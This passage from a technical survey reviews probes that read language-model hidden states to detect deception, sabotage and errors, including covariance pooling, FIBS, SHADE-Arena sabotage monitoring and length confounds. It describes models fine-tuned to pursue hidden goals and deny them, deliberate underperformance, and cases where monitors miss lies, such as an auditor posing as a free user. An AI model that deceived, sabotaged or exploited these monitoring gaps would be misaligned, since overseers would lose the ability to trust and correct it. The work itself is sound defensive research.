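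In one version of the probe, the monitor appends "Was your last response deceptive?" to the conversation, fills in "No" as the model's reply, and scores the hidden state at that reply. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) describes this version's reported performance as near-perfect at separating deceptive responses from control responses. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Apollo Research, 2025), a short summary of the same project, adds that the probe fires far less on ordinary responses unrelated to deception.

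If a model's next-token probabilities were more evenly spread when it lied, a deception probe could succeed by tracking their entropy rather than deception itself. Researchers tested this in 2026 on models including ones with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. The correlation between deception scores and output entropy was at most 0.454. When the researchers removed the part of the signal that entropy could predict, the probes' AUROC changed by no more than 0.004, whereas the AUROC of a probe that read only entropy would have fallen to about 0.5. The probes therefore didn't depend on entropy, although it was sometimes correlated with deception. The test didn't cover the scatter of the hidden states, which can vary while the output's entropy stays the same.

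In the same experiments, the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their scores fell sharply when the writing style changed. Adding varied styles to the training data brought the average AUROC back up to between 0.979 and 0.983, even on styles absent from that data.

*Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) describes earlier probes that caught most deception but also raised many false alarms. They seemed to distinguish recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. In the version published as *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the instructions researchers gave the model when collecting training data explained 70% of a probe's performance. Probes aimed at one kind of deception, such as concealment or exaggeration, improved accuracy by 20% on average across ten scenarios.

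*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* looks for the parts of a probe that transfer. It splits the hidden states into principal components and asks a language model to judge, from the inputs that activate each component most and least, whether the component reflects deception in general. Training a probe on only the best-rated components closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and an ideal choice of components on a test about reporting insider trading, and 25% on a test of deliberate underperformance. All these repairs change which directions the probe reads, without adding a measure of spread.

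### Covariance pooling

An answer contains many tokens, so a monitor that reads all of them has to combine their hidden states into something of fixed size. The usual method is mean pooling, which takes their average. Dooms, Wang and Pearce (2026), in Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling*, average products of coordinates instead. (Goodfire is a company that studies the internals of neural networks.)

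The method first multiplies each token's hidden state hₜ by two learned matrices, which gives two short vectors, Lᵀhₜ and Rᵀhₜ. It then forms their outer product, a table containing every product of a coordinate from the first vector with a coordinate from the second. Averaging these tables over the T tokens gives

P = (1/T) Σₜ (Lᵀhₜ)(Rᵀhₜ)ᵀ,

and a classifier takes the entries of P as its input. If both short vectors have 64 coordinates, P has 4,096 entries however long the text is.

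Goodfire's motivating example is that some proteins bind to an RNA molecule only if a certain sequence, called a motif, sits exactly on a loop in the molecule. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state is 1 where the motif occurs and another is 1 where there is a loop. A molecule with the motif on the loop might give two tokens with the values (1, 1) and (0, 0). A molecule with the motif elsewhere would give (1, 0) and (0, 1).

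Both molecules have a mean of (½, ½), so no classifier can distinguish them after mean pooling. Covariance pooling separates them because the average product of the two coordinates is ½ for the first molecule and 0 for the second. Something similar could happen with lies, where one coordinate might mark a claim as false and another might mark it as the assistant's own assertion. The two would occur together when the model lies, but separately when it quotes a myth and then corrects it.

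However, the two molecules have the same spread. Both have a total variance of ½, and in both the path from the first token to the second has length √2. Their covariance matrices also have the same eigenvalues, ½ and 0, so the log-determinant can't distinguish them, whatever constant one adds. They differ only in whether the two coordinates rise together or in turn. A covariance probe can therefore succeed even when the hidden states are equally spread out.

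A little algebra shows what such a probe measures. If the classifier is linear, with a table of weights W, its score before adding a constant is

(1/T) Σₜ hₜᵀAhₜ, where A = LWRᵀ.

This is a quadratic score for each token, averaged over the tokens. Because the uncentred second moment is C + μμᵀ, the average splits into two parts:

μᵀAμ + tr(AC).

The first part depends only on the mean hidden state, and the second adds up the entries of the covariance C with weights from A. A covariance probe can get its accuracy from either part. Goodfire tried subtracting the mean, which would leave only the second part, and found no improvement.

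Goodfire first tested covariance pooling on a genomic model called NTv3. It raised R², the share of variation explained, by 52.9% over mean pooling on predictions of 39 kinds of measurement along the genome. It also raised AUROC by 8.4% over mean pooling on predictions of which of 763 biological terms apply to a gene. Goodfire presents these as small experiments to check that the approach works.

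Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, applied the method to language models that forecast news events. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, gives a probability that each of its forecasts is right. They trained mean, covariance and attention probes to predict whether a forecast would turn out correct. Attention probes average the tokens using learned weights.

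The covariance probe that Sarfati and colleagues chose ranked forecasts no better than the model's stated probability, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.758. But its probabilities were closer to actual success rates, with an average gap of 4.4 percentage points against 9.3 for the stated probabilities. These results may slightly overstate the probe's performance, because the researchers appear to have chosen its type and layer from results on the same test questions. On another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the best covariance probe had an AUROC of 0.790, and the mean-pooling probe they preferred had 0.768.

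The labels in these tests distinguish right forecasts from wrong ones, not honest statements from lies. Sarfati and colleagues describe one experiment as a lie detector. They removed a news article from the prompt, or inserted a false one, and compared the change in the stated probability with the change in a probe's output. The two changes had a rank correlation of 0.565. For removed articles, the correlation between changes in the forecast and changes in the written reasoning was only 0.215. But this experiment used an attention probe rather than a measure of spread, and a model whose reasoning omits an influence on its forecast isn't necessarily lying.

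### Quadratic probes on four kinds of lie

Moustafa and colleagues tested whether more flexible probes detect lies better. One was a degree-2 probe, which adds products of coordinates to a linear score. They trained the probes on data that included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on other kinds of lies.

In the first test, the model is instructed to convince the user of something false about itself. In the second, the model has been fine-tuned to use the user's gender but deny knowing it. The last two tests concern dangerous knowledge. In one, the model picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and in the other, it denies knowing how to do something that it does know how to do. The table gives AUROCs at about two-thirds of the model's depth.

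| Lie | Linear, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | Quadratic, Mistral | Linear, Gemma-2-27B | Quadratic, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about itself | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Secret about the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Wrong answer on a dangerous topic | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Denial of dangerous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

The quadratic probe did worse than the linear one on Mistral in three of four tests. On Gemma it did slightly better on average, mainly because the linear probe ranked denials of dangerous knowledge backward, while the quadratic probe was close to chance. On Mistral, both probes ranked those denials almost perfectly backward. A probe trained on half of the same dataset, using a follow-up question, had an AUROC of 0.95 on the other half, so the hidden states did contain the relevant information. But as with Chain-of-Embedding,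 knowing when to reverse the score requires labels.

These results provide little evidence about spread, because Moustafa and colleagues trained the probes on the hidden states of individual tokens but tested them on the average hidden state of each response. For a linear probe, scoring the average is equivalent to averaging the token scores. For a quadratic probe, it keeps μᵀAμ but drops tr(AC), the only term that depends on how the response's hidden states vary. The mismatch between training and testing may also have made the quadratic probe less accurate.

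### FIBS

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained a deception probe that does use the covariance across tokens. They avoid the question of intent by targeting knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes are false. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts, half of them with such a falsehood. In the training data, the truth is clear from the transcript or common knowledge. For example, the assistant may report a different result from the one a tool returned. Most transcripts end with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a true or false reply.

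They compared four kinds of probe, all trained on labelled falsehoods and all using six layers between 30% and 90% of the way through the model. The sizes are for Qwen3.5-397B.

| Probe | What it reads | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Last token, each layer separately | 24,582 |
| Small neural network | Last token, each layer separately | 6,294,534 |
| Covariance | All tokens of the last question and reply, layers together | 3,178,881 |
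| Axial | All tokens of the last question and reply, layers together | 7,347,969 |

The axial probe is a small transformer that attends first across tokens and then across layers. The linear and neural-network probes average their scores over the six layers.

The covariance probe adapts Goodfire's method. At each token, it rescales the six hidden states to a standard length and joins them into one long vector. A learned matrix reduces that vector to 64 numbers. The probe computes the covariance C of these numbers over the tokens, this time subtracting the mean, and then calculates

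S = (0.9C + (0.1v + 0.00001)I)^(1/2),

where v is the average variance of the 64 numbers. As in shrinkage LDA, adding a multiple of the identity matrix keeps the result stable when there are few data points, which here are tokens. A second learned matrix gives a separate average over the tokens, m, which also has 64 numbers. The final score has the form

Σᵢⱼ BᵢⱼSᵢⱼ + w·m + b.

Hollinsworth and colleagues compute the first term using 256 learned features, but each feature is a weighted sum of S's entries, so together they are equivalent to a single table of weights, B.

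If B were the identity matrix, the first term would be the sum of the standard deviations along the cloud's principal axes, which measures total spread. The trained probes could therefore be detecting that lies scatter more than true statements. They could equally be detecting two features that occur together in lies, like the motif and the loop, or relying mostly on the mean. Hollinsworth and colleagues have released the probes, so other researchers can inspect B.

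### Results on sabotage

In the sabotage tests, AI agents carried out ordinary computer tasks in simulated environments. In some runs, the agent also had a hidden instruction to do something harmful that the user hadn't asked for. A language model labeled the point where the agent began the harmful task, and a good monitor should flag every step from then on.

The monitor checks for harmful actions by scoring statements about them, since an action isn't itself true or false. After each step the agent takes, the monitor appends a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" It computes the probe's score with "No" filled in as the reply, then with "Yes", and takes the difference. The agent never sees the question while it works.

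The first tests used 14 of the 26 scenarios in a benchmark called SHADE-Arena. On most of the larger models, the four probes' AUROCs differed by at most 0.05. The exception was Kimi K3, where the covariance and axial probes both scored 0.98, the neural network 0.94 and the linear probe 0.89. The differences were much larger at a strict threshold. The table gives the percentage of harmful-task steps that each probe flagged at the threshold where it also flagged 1% of other steps.

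| Agent | Linear | Neural network | Covariance | Axial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16.4 | 30.5 | 64.5 | 61.2 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6 | 39.2 | 29.1 | 29.9 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 16.1 | 28.6 | 32.9 | 38.6 |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 18.7 | 23.2 | 3.2 | 9.0 |

On Qwen3.5-397B, the covariance probe flagged 73.0%, the axial probe 50.3% and the neural network 21.8%. The covariance probe was the best of the four methods on five of the nine models, including four of the five Qwen models. It was the worst on Nemotron-3 Ultra and Nano, so an operator can't assume it will be the right choice for a new model.

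Results for Kimi K3 were similar on BashArena, a larger set of system-administration tasks. The covariance and axial probes had AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99 with all three follow-up questions tested, while the other two probes had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.85. On a sample of steps from each run, the covariance probe detected 92% of harmful-task steps by Kimi K3, 73% by Qwen3.5-397B and 66% by Nemotron-3 Ultra, again with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It outperformed every text-reading monitor on the same steps.

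### How much credit does the covariance deserve?

The covariance probe differs from the linear probe in at least four ways. It reads more tokens, combines the layers before scoring them, learns many more weights and uses products of coordinates. Hollinsworth and colleagues report no version that uses only the mean or only the covariance, so their results don't show how much each difference matters.

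The axial probe partly tests whether the covariance itself helps, because it reads the same tokens and layers without explicitly computing a covariance. On Kimi K3, it did almost as well as the covariance probe, and both did far better than the linear one. This suggests that the gain came mostly from reading several tokens and layers together. On Qwen3.5-397B, the covariance probe was 23 points ahead of the axial one, so its form may have helped there. But that form includes the mean, and the covariance probe also has fewer than half as many weights as the axial probe, which could have made it less prone to overfitting.

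The missing experiment is a simple comparison of the full probe with a version that lacks the covariance term, which would show what the covariance adds. Without that term, the score depends only on w·m. Since m is a linear function of the hidden state averaged over tokens, this version is a linear probe on that average, with the six layers concatenated.

In the sabotage tests, the monitor computes the covariance over the tokens of the appended question and its one-word reply, not the tokens of the agent's actions. It then subtracts the "Yes" score from the "No" score. Later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so the question's hidden states are identical in the two versions, and the whole difference comes from the few tokens of the reply. The result therefore doesn't directly measure whether an agent's hidden states scatter while it carries out a harmful task.

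### Lies about the model itself

A monitor that reads the transcript can catch many acts of sabotage. Lies about the model's own beliefs or goals are harder to catch, because the same sentence may be true when one model writes it and false when another does.

One of the FIBS tests uses multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way in all ten neutral samples. The researchers added a misleading hint and kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without help. Since the ten neutral samples agreed, semantic entropy on the original question is 0 and can't identify the lies. The covariance and axial probes consistently beat the linear and neural-network probes on this test, and the axial probe was close to perfect on Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters.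 But on the smallest Qwen and Nemotron models, both multi-token probes flagged at least 20% of honest replies at a threshold meant to flag 5%.

A second test uses politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely. All four probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. But with a threshold chosen on the training data, the covariance and axial probes caught all of Kimi K3's deceptive answers, while the neural network caught 43% and the linear probe 17%. The linear probe still ranked the answers well, but its scores had shifted, so most of the deceptive answers fell on the wrong side of the threshold.

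In a third test, the covariance probe had no advantage. Researchers had fine-tuned eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. One version invents citations on AI-safety questions. The probes had to separate these false denials from honest denials of goals the model didn't have. The median AUROC was 0.90 for the linear and covariance probes, 0.89 for the neural network and 0.91 for the axial probe.

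Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. This score needs no training, and its median AUROC was 0.91, the same as that of the trained probes. An untrained spread score would therefore have to beat both the trained probes and this score.

### When the model doesn't represent its statement as false

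A detector of knowing falsehoods depends on the model's beliefs. If a model represents a harmful act as justified, or a false explanation of its behaviour as the real one, then a denial based on that belief isn't a knowing falsehood. A probe that works as intended should give the denial a low score, even though it misleads the user.

The weakest result in the hidden-goal test came from a model that had learned to answer mathematics questions wrongly in English but correctly in Spanish, and to deny that it was underperforming. All four probes had AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.64 on its denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the model didn't represent itself as having this goal when the conversation contained no mathematics. When they added an earlier turn in which it answered a mathematics question wrongly, the axial probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

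Another model shows the dependence on belief more directly. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to recommend a fictional cloud company to enterprise customers and to deny doing so. With free-tier users, it behaved like the original model. The two situations differ only in one line of the system prompt. With the threshold set for 2% false alarms, the axial probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers, which were lies, and 2% of similar denials to free-tier users, where the model had no such goal.

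This is the right behaviour for a lie detector, but it limits what an auditor can learn. If the auditor questioned the model as a free user, the model would pass the test but could still mislead enterprise customers.

### Low recall at strict thresholds

A monitor with a high AUROC may still catch little deception at an acceptable rate of false alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents under pressure, a linear probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification when the threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the threshold flagged 1%. Both figures would fit a test with 37 such runs, of which the probe caught 21 and then 7, so the exact size of the fall may be uncertain. For a broader target that also included concealment and equivocation, the AUROC was 0.943, and the detector caught 35.9% at the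 2% threshold.

The hidden states in this test came from GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed transcripts of runs by Google's Gemini models. So the probe could detect signs of deception in the transcripts, but not anything that happened only inside Gemini. A spread score computed the same way would have the same limitation.

False-alarm rates per step also understate how many runs an operator would have to check. In the FIBS sabotage tests, honest runs by Qwen3.5-397B averaged about 31 steps on SHADE-Arena and 78 on BashArena. If each step independently had a 1% chance of setting off a false alarm, 27% of the shorter runs and 54% of the longer ones would contain at least one. The actual shares are probably lower because false alarms tend to cluster in the same runs, but they would still be far above 1%.

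### Untrained spread scores remain untested on lies

None of these studies tests an untrained spread or path-length score on deliberate lies. The covariance probes are all trained with labels, and the one in FIBS ignores token order, so it can't measure path length.

An experimenter could start with the model that recommends the cloud company, asking it the same question as an enterprise customer and as a free user. The experimenter could keep pairs of denials with similar wording and length, then compute the variance and the path length per token over each denial. Topic and format would be the same in both groups, so they could not explain a difference in spread. On this model's lies, the axial probe had an AUROC of 0.997 and the output-based score had an AUROC of 0.99, so even a good spread score could improve on them only slightly. It would be useful only if it worked without labels on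 models whose answers to direct questions reveal less.

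## Does greater spread mean failure on every task and model?

Some published studies using untrained spread scores find greater spread in wrong answers, and others find it in right ones. The result can change with the formula, the kind of error, the length of the text and the task, so an operator can't tell from theory alone whether a high or a low score should be the warning.

The disagreement is clearest for the spread of tokens within one layer. In D²HScore, Ding and colleagues treat low dispersion as the warning sign. Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026) instead treat high dispersion as the warning sign in *D-Score*. They suggest that the hidden states of a well-supported text stay close to a few dominant directions, while an unsupported claim adds traces of doubt or counter-evidence in other directions.

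The D-Score counts the strong directions in a text's hidden states. The tokens' hidden states form the columns of a matrix, whose singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … measure how strongly the states extend along each main direction. A direction counts as strong if σ₁/σᵢ is at most a threshold τ. If the singular values are 10, 6, 4 and 1 and τ = 3, the D-Score is 3. Raimondi and colleagues report that the D-Score beat the other methods they tried on two collections of annotated texts, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

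Both findings could be correct, because the two scores measure different things. Suppose the tokens of a right answer have variances of 100, 1 and 1 along three axes, the tokens of a wrong answer have a variance of 20 along each axis, and both sets are centred at zero. The right answer has more total variance (102 against 60), as Ding and colleagues would expect. But with τ = 3, its D-Score is 1, while the wrong answer's is 3.

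### The signs side by side

Three other studies each measure spread over a different set. *Tracing the Traces* (Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues, 2025) splits reasoning models' traces into 500-token segments and measures how far the average hidden state moves between segments. *Geometry of Divergence* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) follows an AI agent's hidden states from one turn of a conversation to the next. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measures how evenly activity is distributed across one layer's neurons at a single token.

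| Study | Set | Statistic | Higher in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Sampled answers | Log-determinant | Wrong answers |
| Hendricks | Prompts | Variance of the cosine change | Confabulations |
| Min and colleagues | Prompts | Variance of layer scores | Wrong answers, in some layers |
| *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* | Prompts | Pattern of the largest variances | Neither, but overall scale not compared |
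| Raimondi and colleagues | Tokens in one layer | Number of strong directions | Hallucinated texts |
| Ding and colleagues | Tokens in each layer | Average distance from the centre | Right answers |
| Wang and colleagues | Layers | Path length divided by end-to-end distance | Right answers |
| Furuya and Tanimura | Successive tokens | Average step in the most active layer | Right answers |
| Vilas and colleagues | Segments of reasoning | Path length | Wrong answers |
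| Vilas and colleagues | Segments of reasoning | End-to-end distance per segment | Right answers |
| Liang and colleagues | Turns | Growth of the variance | Successful episodes |
| Brzezinka | Neurons at one token | Evenness of activity | Sign not reported |

The table gives each study's main finding, and some of these signs reverse on other models, as Chain-of-Embedding's did.

Brzezinka's score separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 on four Polish-language models. However, Brzezinka reports the larger of the AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so a reversed ranking would also score above 0.5. The score also detects unfamiliar names rather than errors. Among famous athletes, it was no better than the entropy of the first answer token at separating right answers from wrong ones.

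### One formula, several kinds of error

The same measure of spread can rise with one kind of error and fall with another. For *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2025), Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues wrote short questions and answers about multiplication, historical dates and counting words, then damaged the answers in controlled ways. They ran the texts through Llama-3.1-8B and computed two measures of spread across tokens.

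Both measures start from a table of dot products between the hidden states of the m tokens, with eigenvalues λ₁ to λₘ. The Hidden Score is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues, (1/m) Σ log λᵢ. Matrix entropy divides each eigenvalue by their total to get a share qᵢ, then computes −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ. High values of either are supposed to indicate a hallucination. These are the AUROCs for the most severe version of each error, with all three subjects combined:

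| Error | Hidden Score | Matrix entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Repeated, contradictory answers | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Answer cut short | 0.83 | 0.39 |

Yeats and colleagues report results for the best of 32 layers in each case, so the Hidden Score's AUROC on contradictory answers was at most 0.03 at every layer.

Length may explain much of this reversal. Yeats and colleagues made answers contradictory by repeating them with different numbers, which lengthened the text. The maximum matrix entropy is ln m, which rises with extra tokens. But the repeated sentences probably have nearly parallel hidden states, which would add many tiny eigenvalues and lower the average logarithm. Cutting an answer short would have the opposite effect on both measures.

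Subject matter also affected the results. For the largest numerical errors, the Hidden Score had an AUROC of 0.92 in multiplication, 0.69 in history and 0.53 in counting. With the subjects combined, the AUROC was 0.57 because the score's typical value differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs* (2026) reports that hallucinations in question answering and summarisation often produced a burst of movement in a narrow band of layers. In dialogue, some hallucinations produced a burst, but others produced weak, diffuse movement similar to that of accurate replies.

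### How length produces a sign

Vilas and colleagues tested three reasoning models on science questions, competition mathematics and route planning. Traces that led to correct answers had a larger end-to-end distance per segment (a correlation of 0.28 with correctness) but a shorter total path (−0.38). Their steps also pointed more consistently towards the final state (0.32). Vilas and colleagues concluded that successful reasoning is more directed and wanders less.

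A difference in length alone could produce all three signs. For example, one trace could have 5 segments and another 17. If every step has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others, neither trace is more directed than the other.

| | 5 segments | 17 segments |
|---|---|---|
| Path length | 4 | 16 |
| End-to-end distance | 2 | 4 |
| End-to-end distance per segment | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Average cosine between a step and the overall movement | 0.50 | 0.25 |

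If wrong answers tend to have longer traces, they will have longer paths and lower values on the other two measures. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that wrong reasoning runs contain substantially more segments than right ones, and that most of the extra segments come after an early mistake.

The same fact reconciles Vilas and colleagues' path lengths with StALT, which is an average per token. A right answer might take 1,000 steps of size 12 and a wrong one 3,000 steps of size 10. The wrong answer's path is then two and a half times as long, even though its average step is smaller.

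Correcting for length can reverse the sign of the correlation between path shape and difficulty. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) measured directness, the end-to-end distance divided by the path length. In the example above, it is 0.50 for the short trace and 0.25 for the long one. Before the correction, harder problems seemed to produce less direct paths. The paper then used a regression to predict each problem's directness from the logarithm of the number of tokens, and kept only the part that length didn't explain. After this correction, harder problems had more direct paths than their length predicted, with median correlations across six reasoning models of 0.41 in programming, 0.05 in mathematics and 0.26 in logic puzzles. These correlations are with difficulty, not error, but a monitor based on path shape would also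 need to account for length.

### Length matching

Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tests whether a score can pick out anomalous prompts, such as toxic messages or spam, using 200 to 250 normal prompts as a reference. To remove the effect of length, Saghir sorts the prompts into up to ten bins by token count and keeps equal numbers of normal and anomalous prompts from each bin. Saghir then computes the AUROC over all the prompts kept and averages it over five random selections.

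Saghir applied this to two scores on Qwen3-0.6B. The first is D²HScore, adapted to use the tokens of the prompt instead of those of a generated answer. The second is a Mahalanobis distance from the normal prompts, computed from nine features of the hidden states' path through the layers, including how much the states turn between layers and how their spread over tokens changes with depth.

| Prompts to detect | Average length relative to normal | Adapted D²HScore, before and after matching | Distance score, before and after matching |
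|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chat | 2.29 | 0.678, 0.504 | 0.419, 0.420 |
| Jailbreaks | 3.27 | 0.836, 0.455 | 0.765, 0.850 |
| Hate speech | 1.00 | 0.551, 0.514 | 0.379, 0.395 |
| Spam | 2.34 | 0.919, 0.530 | 0.828, 0.848 |

The adapted D²HScore lost nearly all its success on the three tasks where the anomalous prompts were much longer, and changed little on hate speech, where the average lengths were equal. This may be because language models often give the first token an unusually large hidden state. If one token lies far from all the others, its effect on the average distance from the centre roughly halves when the text doubles in length. Longer prompts would then look less spread out regardless of their content.

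Length can also hide a signal. A third score, which measures how unevenly the distance from normal changes between layers, rose from 0.528 to 0.805 on spam after matching for length.

Matching prompts by length removes some of them from the test, and on spam only 30% remained for the distance score. The matched results therefore apply only to lengths at which both kinds of message occur. They also don't show that D²HScore fails on generated answers, since Saghir tested prompts. But Ding and colleagues' results would be more convincing if they had also controlled for length.

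### Backward distance scores

After length matching, the distance score still tended to rank anomalous prompts below normal ones on toxic chat and hate speech. The nine features it used did contain useful information, because a linear classifier trained on the same features with labelled examples had an AUROC of 0.644 on new, length-matched hate-speech data, compared with 0.444 for the distance score. On new toxic-chat data, the figures were 0.656 and 0.457.

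To see how this can happen, consider a group of points z with centre ν and covariance C, and a reference centre μ. Each point's deviation from the reference is the sum of two parts:

z − μ = (z − ν) + (ν − μ).

Squaring the length of this sum gives ‖z − ν‖² + ‖ν − μ‖² + 2(z − ν)·(ν − μ). The average of z − ν over the group is zero, so the last term averages to zero as well. The average of ‖z − ν‖² is the total variance, tr C. Hence

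average squared distance = ‖ν − μ‖² + tr C.

The average squared distance is therefore the squared displacement of the group's centre plus the group's spread. For a Mahalanobis distance with weights P, the same steps give (ν − μ)ᵀP(ν − μ) + tr(PC). The result doesn't require Gaussian data.

A group can therefore have a more distant centre and still score lower. Suppose the reference centre is 0, normal prompts have the values −4, −2, 2 and 4, and anomalous ones have 1, 2, 2 and 3. The normal group is centred at 0, and its average squared distance of 10 comes entirely from spread. The anomalous group is centred at 2, and its average squared distance is 4.5, with 4 from the offset of its centre and 0.5 from spread. Ranking prompts by distance from 0 gives an AUROC of 0.25. Ranking them by signed value gives 0.625, so a linear classifier can use a coordinate even when distance along it tends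 to rank normal prompts above anomalous ones.

The hate-speech result follows this pattern. Displacement contributed 0.38 more to the average squared distance for hateful prompts than for normal ones, but spread contributed 2.08 less. From Saghir's figures, the spread term was about 10 for normal prompts and 8 for hateful ones. With nine features, a moderate drop in the spread of each can outweigh a small shift of the centre.

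The identity may also explain why Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting had near-chance results on TruthfulQA. Wrong answers could be displaced but more tightly grouped, so that the two effects cancel. However, Min and colleagues found weak evidence of wider scatter.

### What happens when the spreads are equal

Saghir tested the role of spread by moving each anomalous point directly towards or away from its group's centre:

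z′ = ν + α(z − ν).

Multiplying each point's distance from its group's centre by α leaves the centre in place and multiplies the spread term by α². Saghir chose α to give the two groups equal spread, then recalculated the AUROC. The hate-speech points, for example, had to move about 12% further from their centre. The table includes a test on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments rated for toxicity.

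| Test | Difference in displacement term | Difference in spread term | AUROC | AUROC with equal spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chat | +0.73 | −2.44 | 0.457 | 0.572 |
| Hate speech | +0.38 | −2.08 | 0.444 | 0.545 |
| Jailbreaks | +4.06 | −1.08 | 0.657 | 0.685 |
| Spam | +5.09 | +4.34 | 0.742 | 0.636 |
| Civil Comments | +0.18 | −0.53 | 0.467 | 0.488 |

Equalizing the spread corrected the reversed ranking on toxic chat and hate speech. It made detection worse on spam, where anomalous messages were more scattered than normal ones and this difference had helped detect them. The changes on jailbreaks and Civil Comments were small enough to be due to chance.

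The Civil Comments results also show a limit of the identity. With equal spread, toxic comments had the larger average squared distance, but the AUROC stayed just below 0.5. A few very distant points can raise a group's average without changing how most pairs rank.

This adjustment can't serve as a detector, because it requires knowing which prompts are anomalous. The adjusted features may also be ones that no real text would produce.

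### Where the reversal recurred

Across five models with 360 million to 4 billion parameters, the distance score was at or below chance on toxic chat and hate speech every time, and above chance on jailbreaks and spam. It was also below chance on ironic tweets, with an AUROC of 0.435, while a classifier trained on labels using the same features reached 0.614. For the irony and Civil Comments tests, Saghir fixed the features and the score's sign before extracting features from the test data, so choosing the sign afterwards can't explain the below-chance results.

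Ten other datasets showed no further clear reversal. The score was above chance on five of them, including prompt injections (0.711) and a change of encyclopedia topic (0.792). Results on the other five were inconclusive. The reversal on the new toxic-chat data is also uncertain, because its 95% interval ran from 0.374 to 0.540.

The clear reversals all came from tasks where the anomalous group's centre had moved little. On the original jailbreak and spam tasks, displacement was large enough to give the right ranking. The ranking also depended on displacement in the quirky-model experiments. A toxic or ironic prompt isn't a model failure, and Saghir's results don't establish which failures would produce a tight group. But they show that a distance score can reverse the ranking even when its features are informative.

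### Spread over the turns of a conversation

Liang and colleagues studied episodes in which an agent talks with a simulated user over many turns. The tasks were mathematics and programming problems revealed piece by piece, and customer service for an airline and a shop. At each turn, they recorded the hidden state of the last token of the user's message at one middle layer. They computed the total variance of the first two states, the first three, and so on, and fitted a line to these values. The slope of this line, which they call the variance slope, is positive if the states spread out as the conversation goes on.

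For example, suppose three turns give the values 0, 2 and 4 on one coordinate. The variance is 2 after two turns and 4 after three (dividing by one less than the number of states), so the slope is 2. If the third value is 1 instead, the variance falls from 2 to 1 and the slope is −1.

Successful episodes had higher variance slopes than failed ones in all six combinations of task and model. The difference was statistically significant in four, but not for the airline task with Qwen3-14B (p = 0.30) or Qwen3-32B (p = 0.057). Liang and colleagues interpret a low slope as a sign that the agent has settled too early on an unproductive approach, in which case its failure would show up as too little spread.

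Failed episodes also ran longer, because the agent retried actions or got stuck. Variance can grow as hidden states accumulate, whether or not the episode succeeds, so Liang and colleagues use exactly one state per turn and number the turns from the start. This stops long messages from adding states, but it doesn't alone remove the effect of extra turns. If variance rises quickly and then levels off, a line fitted over twenty turns will be flatter than one fitted over five. Comparing episodes at the same turn avoids this problem, and Liang and colleagues plot this comparison for mathematics.

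They also used the variance slope to decide when an agent should reason at length before acting. On the shop tasks, Qwen3-14B succeeded 28.6% of the time without such reasoning, 36.1% when it reasoned on the first two turns only, and 39.3% when a high slope could also trigger reasoning on later turns. But high slopes were typical of successful episodes, so the improvement doesn't confirm that a low slope predicts failure. Extra reasoning may simply help on many turns, and they didn't compare their trigger with one that fires equally often at random.

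### What it takes to fix the sign

Normal examples are enough to set a score's centre, its scale and the threshold for a given false-alarm rate, but labelled failures from the same model and task are needed to tell whether failures score high or low.

An operator needs more labels to determine the sign when the signal is weaker. With an AUROC of 0.29, as for Chain-of-Embedding on Qwen3-8B, 20 right and 20 wrong answers would give the wrong sign about 1% of the time. With an AUROC of 0.444, as on hate speech, the same number would give the wrong sign about 27% of the time, and the operator would need roughly 250 answers of each kind to bring this below 2%.

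Those labelled examples can't also be used to measure how good the detector is. Brzezinka chose the best layer, formula and sign for each test using 84 names, then repeated the procedure with the labels shuffled. The average result was still about 0.65, even though shuffling had left nothing to detect. A fair test fixes these choices first and then uses new examples. Raimondi and colleagues likewise choose the D-Score's layer, τ and alarm threshold on validation data, so the method needs labels even though it trains no classifier.

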